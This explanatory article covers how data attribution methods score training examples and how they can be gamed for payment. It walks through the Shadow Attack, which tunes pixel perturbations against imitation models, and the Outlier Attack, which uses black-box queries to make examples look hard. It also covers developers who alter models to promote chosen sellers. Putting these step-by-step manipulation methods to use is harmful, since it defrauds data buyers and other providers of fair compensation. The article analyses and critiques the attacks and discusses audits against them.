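# Robustness of data attribution methods to adversarial training points

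## How attribution methods turn training examples into shares of credit

Data attribution scores how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's output on some other example. The training examples may be labelled photographs, emails or recordings, and the output may be a class label for a new photograph or a generated melody. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled data and trace a model's errors to their source, and have proposed using them to decide how much to pay people. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a royalty scheme for AI-generated music in which a platform estimates how much each recording contributed to a generated song, then multiplies that share by the streams or licences the song brings in. They prefer royalties to a one-time licence fee because royalties grow with the platform's revenue.

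When data providers are paid according to their attribution scores, they have a reason to alter their data to raise those scores. For the purpose of payment, an attribution method is robust if alterations that don't make the data more useful don't increase the provider's credit. How hard this is to achieve depends on what the method computes.

### Removing one example

Most attribution methods start from a counterfactual: what would change if this example were missing? Take a model with trained parameters $\hat\theta$, a training example $z$, and a validation example $v$ on which someone wants to explain the model's behaviour. The loss $L(v,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on $v$. Delete $z$, train again to get parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$, and compare:

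$$\text{LOO}(z,v) = L(v,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(v,\hat\theta)$$

This is the leave-one-out score. A positive score means that removing $z$ raised the loss on $v$, so $z$ had helped. Deng and colleagues define their score in the same direction, but use the log-likelihood of a generated piece instead of the loss.

From here on, a positive score means that the training example helped, but papers differ on the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, in which a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define the basic influence quantity with the opposite sign. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, print the influence function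 with a minus sign in front and then pay for the highest-scoring examples, which, read literally, would reward the most harmful ones.

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute because it requires one extra training run per example. For the 55,000 handwritten digits in one of Koh and Liang's tests, it would take 55,000 extra runs.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang avoid the retraining with a tool from robust statistics, which studies how far single observations can move an estimate. They calculate how the trained parameters would change if the weight of $z$ changed by a tiny amount, instead of deleting $z$.

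Suppose $\hat\theta$ minimises the average training loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. At the minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. Now add a small extra term $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the average. The minimum moves to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Call the movement $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$. Close to the old minimum, $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)$ is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Keeping only first-order terms leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and so

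$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss on $z$ gives the direction and strength of the pull that $z$ exerts on the parameters. The inverse Hessian of the training loss converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull moves the parameters much further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because moving them in a steep direction would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

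Two short steps remain. By the chain rule, the loss on $v$ changes by $\nabla L(v,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. And since each example carries weight $1/n$ in the average, removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$L(v,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(v,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\nabla L(v,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training example, so the usual score drops it:

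$$\tau_{\text{IF}}(z,v)=\nabla L(v,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A model with one parameter shows how this works. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model predicts one number $\theta$, and the loss is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. Training gives the mean, $\hat\theta=4$, and $H=1$. For the validation example $v=6$, the gradient is $4-6=-2$. The gradient of the training number 10 is $4-10=-6$, and its score is the product of the two, 12. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 score −6, −4 and −2. Their signs differ from that of the 10 because the 10 pulled the mean towards 6 and the other three pulled it away. Dividing by $n=4$, the influence function predicts that removing the 10 raises the loss on $v$ by 3. Actual retraining moves the mean to 2 and raises the loss from 2 to 8, a change of 6. Here the influence function gets the sign and the ranking right, but its prediction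 for the 10 is half the actual change.

The fit can be much better on larger problems. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, on the 55,000 digits and found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential training images. For a small convolutional network that had not fully converged, the correlation was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. However, they retrained that network from its already trained parameters, which excluded the variation that starting from scratch would bring.

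The derivation is less well justified for neural networks in general. It assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but practitioners usually stop well before any minimum, at a point where the Hessian may not have a usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the standard fix, which is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. This constant, known as damping, also limits how far the estimate can move along flat directions. Some newer theoretical support comes from *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), which proves that under certain assumptions the influence function is the limit of differentiating through a long training run step by step, without requiring the loss to have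 a single minimum.

The Hessian of a large network is also too large to invert directly in practice. For a network with $p$ parameters, it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Software instead approximates the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(v,\hat\theta)$ once for each validation example, then takes its dot product with every training gradient. The approximation may use an iterative procedure or a compressed form of the Hessian, and either adds error.

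### Three other scores

The crudest shortcut is to leave the Hessian out. The gradient dot product is

$$\tau_{\text{GD}}(z,v)=\nabla L(v,\hat\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *f-INE* that if training takes one small step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on $v$ falls by about $\eta$ times this product. The score therefore approximates the immediate benefit of one more step on $z$, rather than how much higher the final loss would be if $z$ had never been in the training data. Wang and colleagues take the method from Charpiat and colleagues' *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021), which uses gradients to measure how similar two inputs are to the network.

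Koh and Liang tested the effect of dropping the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, from the influence calculation for a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training 7 looked helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 looked harmful. With it, many of the harmful images were 7s.

TRAK keeps a version of the Hessian and shrinks it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters near their final values. They track the log-odds of the correct label, $f(v)=\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}$, where $p(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. In the linearised network the gradient $\nabla f(z_i)$ plays the part of the example's input features, and the whole training problem becomes a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had an accurate leave-one-out formula since 1981. The gradients are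 still as long as the list of parameters, possibly millions of entries, so Park and colleagues multiply each by a random matrix that maps it to a much shorter vector $\phi$. Random projection of this kind roughly preserves dot products, and the formula needs little else. With $\Phi$ as the matrix of all projected training gradients, the score is

$$\tau_{\text{TRAK}}(z_i,v)=\phi(v)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

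It approximates how far the log-odds on $v$ would drop if $z_i$ were removed from the training data. The last factor is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label of $z_i$, so a training example that the model classifies correctly with near certainty receives almost no credit. The full method averages these terms over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

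To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and compared the outcomes with the total score of the examples in each half. TRAK ordered the outcomes about as well as a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained models, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

Data Shapley starts from a different counterfactual. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, consider leave-one-out unfair as a measure of value. Two interchangeable examples bring out the difficulty. If the model needs at least one of them, removing either changes nothing, so both score zero although together they are indispensable. Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over every possible subset $S$ of the other data $D$:

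$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$. For a single validation example $v$, it can be minus the loss on $v$. Equivalently, suppose we add the training examples one at a time in a random order and retrain after each addition. Example $i$'s share of credit is the improvement in performance when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Each of the two interchangeable examples comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

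Ghorbani and Zou derive Shapley's formula, up to a constant factor, from three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal scores, and scores for separate performance measures add up. Leave-one-out also satisfies these conditions. Only Shapley's formula also meets a fourth requirement from game theory, that the scores of all examples sum to the total gain $V(D)-V(\varnothing)$, which fixes the constant at $1/n$. The number of subsets doubles with each added example, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the examples and stop partway through each one when further additions barely change performance.

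### Self-influence, leverage and outliers

Setting $v=z$ in the influence function gives the self-influence of a training example:

$$\tau_{\text{IF}}(z,z)=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The self-influence of a training example $z$ estimates, up to the factor $1/n$, how much worse the model would do on $z$ if it had not been trained on $z$. Self-influence cannot be negative if the Hessian is positive definite. In the one-parameter example, the training numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have self-influences of 9, 4, 1 and 36. The outlier's gradient is twice that of the next most distant number, and its self-influence is four times as large because the gradient enters the formula twice.

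Koh and Liang used self-influence to find bad labels. They flipped the labels on a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails in a spam-filtering task, then simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence. This reviewer repaired the data with fewer checks than one who started with the emails that had the highest training loss.

Leverage is a related quantity that concerns an example's position among the others. An example with high leverage has features that few other examples share, so the fitted model depends on it alone in that direction. For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give it as

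$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of features and $H_{\text{sum}}$ is the Hessian of the summed (not averaged) loss. Put this together with the formula for self-influence and the two turn out to be closely tied: self-influence equals $n\,h_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$. The fraction is the odds the model gives against the example's own label. At the same leverage, an example that the model gets right with probability 0.5 has 99 times the self-influence of one that it gets right with probability 0.99.

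Leverage also accounts for part of the error in the one-parameter example. Removing an example takes away its share of the Hessian as well as its gradient, but the influence function leaves out the change in the Hessian. In linear models, dividing the estimated parameter change by $1-h_i$ corrects for this (some scores designed to resist manipulation build on such rescaling). When the model is the mean of four numbers, each number has a leverage of ¼. The influence function predicts that removing the 10 shifts the mean by 1.5, and the correction gives the true shift, $1.5/(1-\frac14)=2$. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence functions typically underestimate the effect of removals when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, as in one of their tests with 2,048 image features and 1,800 photographs. Park and colleagues dropped the corresponding correction from TRAK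 because it made little difference to their estimates.

Koh and Liang identify two reasons why outliers tend to have large scores. A poorly fitted example has a high loss and therefore a large gradient, and an unusual example pulls the parameters in a direction that little other data constrains. Neither reason determines whether the score is positive or negative. In another experiment, Koh and Liang predicted hospital readmission from a training set of about 20,000 patients that included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. For a child whom the model misclassified, those four had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patients. The one child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative scores.

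Data Shapley calls for similar caution, because an unusual example affects the model more but receives credit only if that effect happens to improve performance. Ghorbani and Zou found mislabelled examples near the bottom of its ranking. When they added white noise to a tenth of a set of dog and fish photographs, the average value of the noisy photographs fell as the noise increased.

### From scores to shares

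A score is not yet a payment. Wang and colleagues study a market in which many providers supply data to one AI developer, and the developer pays by a simple rule taken from the first version of Deng and colleagues' music proposal. For each validation example, the $k$ training examples with the highest scores each earn a fixed amount and all others earn nothing. Their reason for the cut-off is that small scores are less reliable than large ones. A provider's compensation share is the fraction of all paid places that its data occupies. If $A$ is the provider's data and $V$ now stands for the set of validation examples,

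$$c(A)=\frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\sum_{z\in A}\mathbf 1\big[\tau(z,v)\text{ is among the top }k\text{ scores for }v\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, $k$ is 100 and there are usually 11,000 training examples, so fewer than 1% of them receive credit from a given validation example.

In this small example with invented scores, provider A supplies two training examples, provider B two and provider C one. There are two validation examples, and $k=2$.

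| Training example | Provider | Score for $v_1$ | Score for $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | **0.9** | −0.2 |
| a2 | A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b1 | B | **0.7** | **0.5** |
| b2 | B | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| c1 | C | −0.8 | **0.4** |

The paid places, in bold, go to a1 and b1 for $v_1$ and to b1 and c1 for $v_2$. Provider A holds one of these four places, B holds two and C holds one, so their shares are 25%, 50% and 25%.

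C's example did a good deal of harm on $v_1$, but the rule does not penalize C for this. B's second example received no credit, even though its score of 0.6 on $v_1$ was higher than either winning score on $v_2$. Only the order of scores within each column matters, so multiplying every score by a thousand would not change the shares. Small score differences near the cut-off can change payments a lot. If a2 had scored 0.45 on $v_2$ instead of 0.3, it would have displaced c1, doubling A's share to 50% and leaving C with nothing.

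### Noise when nobody is cheating

Differences of that size can arise without any tampering, partly because the scores are approximations. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such scores work for paying musicians. They fine-tuned an audio-generation model, Stable Audio Open, on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time, to measure each catalogue's true effect on 200 generated outputs. They compared these effects with the scores from two attribution methods, EKFAC (an influence function with a compressed Hessian) and D-TRAK (a relative of TRAK for diffusion models).

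The scores ran opposite to the true contribution for six of the 22 artists under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK. The two methods did about equally well by rank correlation, but their numerical scales differed roughly a thousandfold. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, at most one artist's scores were precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. That result depends on how much the model assumes artists dislike an uneven income, but the reversed signs do not. A common change of scale would not affect the top-$k$ rule, but the reversals would.

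Deng and colleagues had reported a more optimistic result, a reasonably high correlation between attribution scores and retraining for symbolic music (notes and chords instead of sound). Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested 100 artists from one of the same song collections, and none reached the royalty threshold. Both results can be true, because a score may match the effects of retraining well enough across thousands of pieces and still be too noisy to set one person's income.

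Randomness in training is the other source of noise. A network starts from random parameters and goes through its data in random order, so, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress, the same dataset yields a different model each time. Removing an example therefore shifts the distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression problem, they found one training point whose removal moved the average prediction the most, and another whose removal moved the average only modestly but made the predictions far more variable. A scheme that assigns credit by average influence would rank the first point higher, though it isn't obvious that this ranking is right.

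Panda and colleagues tested how much the order of the training data affects influence scores. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The first image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. They also repeated training with different random seeds and compared the examples identified as influential in each run. These sets overlapped little for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products during training.

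This is a problem for the top-$k$ rule, which is based on the idea that the highest scores are the trustworthy ones. The experiment used a small network and a subset of the digits, so the instability may be milder elsewhere. Averaging over several trained models, as Park and colleagues recommend, should reduce it but requires training all of them. If shares are computed from a single training run, a provider's share can change from one run to the next even when the data stays the same.

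## The Shadow Attack: perturbing data against imitation models

Retraining alone can move a provider's share up or down. Wang and colleagues asked whether a provider could deliberately raise its share with changes to its data too small to attract attention. They designed the Shadow Attack, in which the provider trains imitations of the developer's model and uses them to decide how to change its data, and the Outlier Attack, which needs only the real model's predictions.

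### What the provider knows and can change

Both attacks assume the same threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker is one of many data providers and wants a larger share of the compensation. The developer collects data in two rounds. It trains a model on the first round's data and deploys it. For the second round, the developer keeps most of the old data, adds new contributions, trains again and pays for the examples with the top $k$ scores. The attacker manipulates its contribution to the second round.

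The overlap between rounds makes the second model fairly predictable. If the developer replaced all its data each time, a manipulation designed around the first model might not work on the next.

The provider may only make small perturbations to real examples. For photographs, this means shifting pixel values slightly. The restriction excludes random noise and invented pictures, which a developer could filter out.

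The provider cannot see the developer's trained parameters, the other providers' data or the scores, and it doesn't know which attribution method the developer uses. But for the Shadow Attack, it has to know what kind of examples the model will be used on, so that it can gather similar ones, and enough about the developer's training procedure to imitate it.

### When the party computing the scores cheats

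Wang and colleagues assume an honest developer, whereas Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, study a dishonest one. This developer trains the model and computes the scores, and may be colluding with a seller. It leaves the data unchanged but searches for slightly different model parameters that put a chosen training example among the top $k$ while keeping test accuracy almost the same. It then computes the influence scores correctly, but on the altered model. Yadav and colleagues tried this on linear classifiers for three photograph datasets, with 50 randomly chosen target examples in each. Allowing accuracy to fall by at most three percentage points, they moved between 64% and 88% of the targets to first place, depending on the dataset. Their baseline, which gives the target extra weight in training, never moved a target to first place. The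 easiest examples to promote were those whose scores were already extreme in either direction. For logistic regression, Yadav and colleagues also construct a dataset in which one training example has a negative score and another a positive score whatever the parameters are, so the negative one can never come first.

A dishonest developer could also leave the model alone and invent the scores, but Yadav and colleagues show how an auditor can catch arbitrary ones. For a fixed model, honest influence scores are a linear function of the validation example's gradient. An auditor who knows the model can submit enough test examples to work out that function, then check whether the scores for further examples fit it. The check misses changes that keep the relation linear, such as multiplying all of one seller's scores by ten or halving everyone's scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*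 (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) addresses the halving case, which saves a developer half its bill if it pays in proportion to the scores, but nothing under the top-$k$ rule, since the order stays the same. The paper's protocol lets a party with little computing power test whether the reported scores predict the results of retraining about as well as the best possible scores would. The number of models this party has to retrain depends on the precision it wants, not on the size of the dataset. An honest developer could still fail the test if its attribution method is a poor approximation.

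The protocol tests scores for a training procedure that both parties have agreed on. To guard against a tampered model, Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of honest training, or a check that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence function assumes. Letting sellers report their own scores would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their economic model, a creator who does so always gains by making the scores look steadier than they are, as long as the contract includes a royalty. They want the platform to compute the scores, with oversight from someone other than the creator, such as a collection society.

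### Training the imitations

The Shadow Attack borrows its main technique from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. These attackers often train "shadow models" on similar data to learn how the real model is likely to behave. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the provider also trains shadow models, computes how its examples would score on them, adjusts the pixels to raise those scores, and submits the altered examples to the developer.

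Training many shadow models helps protect the attack against unstable scores. A perturbation tuned to a single model might depend on that model's random initialization and fail on the developer's model. A perturbation that raises the scores on 50 separately trained models is more likely to work on another model of the same kind.

Ideally the provider would maximise its compensation share directly. Two things prevent this. An example either makes the top $k$ or doesn't, so a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves the share exactly where it was, and an optimiser that follows slopes has nothing to follow. The cut-off also depends on the scores of other providers' examples, which the attacker can't see. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the share with a sum of scores. If $\tilde A$ is the perturbed version of the provider's data, $V'$ its own sample of likely validation examples and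 $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{50}$ the parameters of the shadow models, the provider looks for small perturbations that maximise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{50}\;\sum_{v\in V'}\;\sum_{z\in\tilde A}\tau(z,v;\theta_m)$$

The sum changes smoothly with every pixel and includes only the provider's data. It also has a separate term for each of the provider's examples, so the provider can perturb the examples one at a time.

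But a larger sum does not always mean more pay. In the small market with providers A, B and C, raising a1's score on $v_1$ from 0.9 to 5 would greatly increase A's sum but not its pay, because a1 already held a paid place for $v_1$. Raising a2's score just enough to double A's share would barely increase the sum.

Yadav and colleagues faced a similar choice when they designed their objective. With $k=10$ and the same limit on accuracy loss, maximising only the target's score succeeded for 44% to 64% of targets. Also lowering the scores of every example ranked above the target raised this to between 60% and 88%. A dishonest developer can lower other examples' scores because altering the model changes every score, whereas a data provider mostly controls the scores of its own data.

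### Why the gradient dot product is enough

The provider still has to choose a score for the sum without knowing which one the developer uses. Data Shapley would require retraining on many subsets for every adjustment. The influence function includes the inverse Hessian, which is awkward to optimise through. For their own attack, Yadav and colleagues needed the gradients of influence scores with respect to the model's parameters. For a linear model with about 206,000 parameters, the direct calculation did not fit on a 12-gigabyte graphics card until they rewrote it.

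Wang and colleagues use the gradient dot product instead. It needs only the gradients of the training and validation examples, and standard software can calculate how it changes with each pixel. Like the influence function and TRAK, it multiplies the training example's gradient by something that depends on the validation example, so a perturbation that turns the training gradient towards the validation gradients has a good chance of raising all three scores.

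Logistic regression with two classes makes this concrete. Label the classes $+1$ and $-1$, and let $q_z$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for example $z$. The gradient dot product is then

$$\tau_{\text{GD}}(z,v)=y_v\,y_z\;q_v\,q_z\;x_v^\top x_z$$

where $y$ is an example's label and $x$ its vector of features. The influence function has the same form, with $H^{-1}$ between $x_v$ and $x_z$. The provider can raise the score by making its image more similar to validation images with the same label, especially those the model finds difficult. Alternatively, it can make the model less sure of the training image's own label. If the example helps on balance, a perturbation that raises $q_z$ from 1% to 20% and leaves the rest of the formula alone multiplies its scores by 20.

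The gradient dot product is a crude substitute because leaving out the inverse Hessian can make harmful examples look helpful, as in Koh and Liang's test with handwritten 7s. A provider who tunes its data to raise the dot product could therefore end up with a lower score under the developer's method. Only experiments can show how often the perturbations carry over.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues used five settings, which differ in the data, the developer's model and the attribution method.

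| Setting | Data | Developer's model | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | MNIST, handwritten digits | Logistic regression | Influence function |
| (b) | Digits, a smaller set of handwritten digits | Small fully connected network | Data Shapley |
| (c) | MNIST | Convolutional network | TRAK |
| (d) | CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | ResNet-18, a deeper image network | TRAK |
| (e) | Text by Shakespeare | NanoGPT, a small language model | TRAK |

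They tested the Shadow Attack in the four image settings, (a) to (d). In the standard design, the developer trained on 10,000 examples in the first round and 11,000 in the second, including 100 from the manipulating provider. The provider trained 50 shadow models, and $k$ was 100.

The attack at least doubled the provider's share in all four settings, with reported inflation ratios from 206% to 456%. It also worked when the provider imitated the developer's ResNet-18 with ResNet-9 networks, which have fewer layers, so the provider evidently doesn't need to know the exact model. It doesn't need to use the right attribution method either, since it always tuned its data against the gradient dot product, which the developer never used.

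The inflation ratios are easy to misread. Each is the new share divided by the old one, so 100% means no change, 206% means slightly more than double, and 456% means 4.56 times the old share, an increase of 356%. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack inflates compensation "by at least 200%", which most readers would take to mean that compensation at least triples.

The figures for setting (a) are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report a share of 0.0098 before the attack and 0.0477 after it, which gives a ratio of about 487%, not the reported 456%. Rounding explains only a few points of the difference. A single wrong digit would explain all of it, because 0.0447 divided by 0.0098 is 456%. With either figure, the share more than quadrupled.

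In setting (a), the provider's 100 examples made up 0.9% of the training data and, before the attack, held about 1% of the paid places. After the attack, they held between 4% and 5%. Because the number of paid places is fixed, the other providers' combined share fell from 99% to a little over 95%. If many providers split that loss, each might mistake it for ordinary variation between training runs.

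Some of the extra credit might be deserved, because the gradient dot product approximates the benefit of one more training step. A provider that maximises it is, to a first approximation, making its data more useful for the validation examples, even though the changes are invisible pixel noise. The compensation share can't show whether the data became more useful, because it depends only on the ranking of scores. A better test would be to train one model on the original examples and another on the perturbed ones, then compare their validation losses. If the losses were about the same, the provider would have earned four times the money for no benefit to the developer.

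### How well the assumptions fit a data market

The assumption furthest from current practice is that developers pay by attribution score. A provider on a fixed fee gains nothing from a higher score, and fixed fees for access to whole collections dominate the large deals from 2020 to 2025 that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) document in *The Economics of AI Training Data*. Of 24 major deals, only seven pay the people who created the data. Similarly, only six of the 73 transactions listed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) mention sharing revenue with contributors.

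One exception is Bria, an image-generation company. According to a 2025 report in Publishers Weekly, a Bria executive described a system that measures how much each licensed asset affects each generated image and guides payouts to data partners. In *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, Gengrui Zhang proposes paying providers in proportion to their influence on each output and calls for more efficient ways to find the top $k$ training examples.

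Two of the researchers behind the Shadow Attack, Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma, also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues that found attribution too noisy for paying music royalties. In that study's economic model, closing half the gap between current and perfect attribution would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher. If attribution improves that much, both royalties and manipulation become more attractive. Less noisy scores might also help the attacker, because scores on the imitation models would better predict scores on the real model.

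Repeated collection with a large overlap is much easier to find in practice. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Google's payments of $60 million a year to Reddit and a five-year agreement between OpenAI and News Corp. A buyer who returns to the same sellers and keeps the data it already has comes close to the threat model's two rounds of collection. Small perturbations are also plausible, because a seller of digital images controls every pixel it delivers.

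Knowing what inputs the model will receive in use is a stronger requirement. In the experiments, the provider could gather validation examples of the same kind as the developer's, and handwritten digits are much alike. For a generative service, the relevant examples are users' requests, which are stored in the platform's logs, where the provider can't see them. A rough guess at those requests may still be enough. When Yadav and colleagues computed scores on test examples that their attack had not used, the manipulation remained more effective for large $k$ than for small $k$. Their attack altered the model rather than the data, but the same pattern should hold here, because an example that falls a few dozen places from first may still be in the top 100.

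Training the imitations would be the main expense. Small image classifiers cost very little to train, and Karchmer and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained three million ResNet-9 networks to estimate attribution scores for CIFAR-10. A photographer or musician could not afford to train 50 imitations of a large generative model from scratch, and most of the companies that license their work probably couldn't either. A provider might save money by fine-tuning copies of an open-weight model, but the Shadow Attack experiments covered only image classifiers. The attack is therefore most plausible where a developer trains a modest, specialised model on data from many sellers and pays them by attribution score. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related opportunity for participants who train a shared model.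 A provider who can't afford imitations but can query the developer's model could still use the Outlier Attack.

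## The Outlier Attack: making ordinary data look unusual to the model

Wang and colleagues designed the Outlier Attack to exploit the tendency of attribution methods to give outliers large scores. The provider takes a real, correctly labelled example and changes it slightly until the developer's current model has low confidence in the correct label. It then submits the altered example, with that label, for the next round of training. The example is now an outlier to the model but still looks like an ordinary photograph to a person. The attack requires no imitation models and no knowledge of the inputs that the developer's model will receive in use.

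### Why a harder example scores higher

The influence function, TRAK and the gradient dot product all depend on the training gradient. By the chain rule, this gradient has two parts: how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and how fast the output changes with the parameters. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) prove that the first part always grows with the loss for single-output models with common losses such as squared error or the logistic loss. With several classes, it usually does.

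For the logistic loss, the first part is the factor $q_z$, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The Shadow Attack can also exploit this factor.

The second part can change too, because the perturbation alters the example's features. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), small changes to the data can reorder influence rankings partly because directions where the data hardly varies get extra weight.

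Changing the label would raise the loss more quickly, but it could also make the scores negative. In the two-class formula for logistic regression, the score contains the product of the training and validation labels, so a photograph of a 3 labelled as an 8 would tend to get negative scores for the validation images it most resembles. A manual check would also catch the wrong label. A reviewer who sorts the data by self-influence might still find a correctly labelled image that is hard for the model to classify, but would see nothing to correct.

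To find the perturbation, the provider can use the developer's deployed model as any customer would. It submits a photograph of a cat, reads the probability of "cat", changes a few pixels slightly and submits the photograph again. If the probability has fallen, the provider keeps the change, and otherwise it tries a different one. A limit on the total change keeps the photograph looking normal. For text, the search has to replace words instead, for instance with near-synonyms.

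Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples, and usually study them as a way to fool a trained model. Here the provider puts them into the next model's training data. The search does not need access to parameters or gradients, but it can take many queries. At 1,000 queries per image, altering 100 images would take 100,000 queries, which a developer might notice if it monitors its traffic.

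### A regression with one altered example

A small regression shows the effect on the scores. The model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, with loss $\frac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The first-round data consist of 24 examples, all with $x=2$. Half have $y=1$ and half have $y=3$, so training gives $\hat\theta=1$. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 4.

A provider has an example with $x=2.5$ and $y=2$. The first-round model predicts 2.5, so the loss is 0.125 and the gradient, $(\theta x-y)x$, is 1.25. For a validation example $v$ with $x=2$ and $y=1$, the gradient is 2. The influence score is therefore $2\times1.25/4=0.625$. The twelve old examples identical to $v$ each score 1, so the provider's example ranks thirteenth.

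Now the provider shifts the feature to $x=3$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. The loss rises to 0.5, the gradient to 3 and the score to $2\times3/4=1.5$, which ranks the point first.

The developer pays according to the second-round model, so the scores need recomputing after that model trains on all 25 examples. The table compares the outcomes for the original and altered versions, and includes a second validation example, $w$, with $x=2$ and $y=3$.

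| After retraining | Original ($x=2.5$) | Altered ($x=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat\theta$ | 0.988 | 0.971 |
| Score for $v$ | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| Score of each old example identical to $v$ | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Score for $w$ | −0.59 | −1.38 |
| Rise in loss on $v$ if the provider's example is removed | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| Combined loss on $v$ and $w$ | 1.0006 | 1.0033 |

The altered example still ranks first for $v$. Its score for $w$ has become more negative by a similar factor, because a larger gradient increases the magnitude of a score, while the sign depends on the directions of the gradients. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) also distinguishes the absolute value of a score, which measures the strength of the influence, from its sign, which gives the direction.

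### Why size alone can pay

The Shadow Attack aims for positive scores on likely validation examples. The Outlier Attack doesn't control the sign of the scores, although an example that keeps its correct label probably still helps the model with others of its class. Under the top-$k$ rule, the attacker can profit even if scores are negative as often as positive, because a large positive score puts an example among the $k$ that are paid, and there is no penalty for a large negative one.

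The cut-off makes this effect stronger. With 11,000 training examples and $k=100$, only the top 0.9% of scores earn anything. Suppose that every provider's scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero, but one provider's scores are 20% more spread out than everyone else's. About 2.5% of that provider's scores would lie above the cut-off, which is 2.7 times the ordinary share. With 50% more spread, the share would be more than six times the ordinary one. Real scores may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would weaken the effect.

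### Whether the scores survive retraining

The provider tunes its example on the first-round model, but the developer computes the scores on the second-round model. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex, influence scores on the two models differ by at most a constant divided by the number of training examples.

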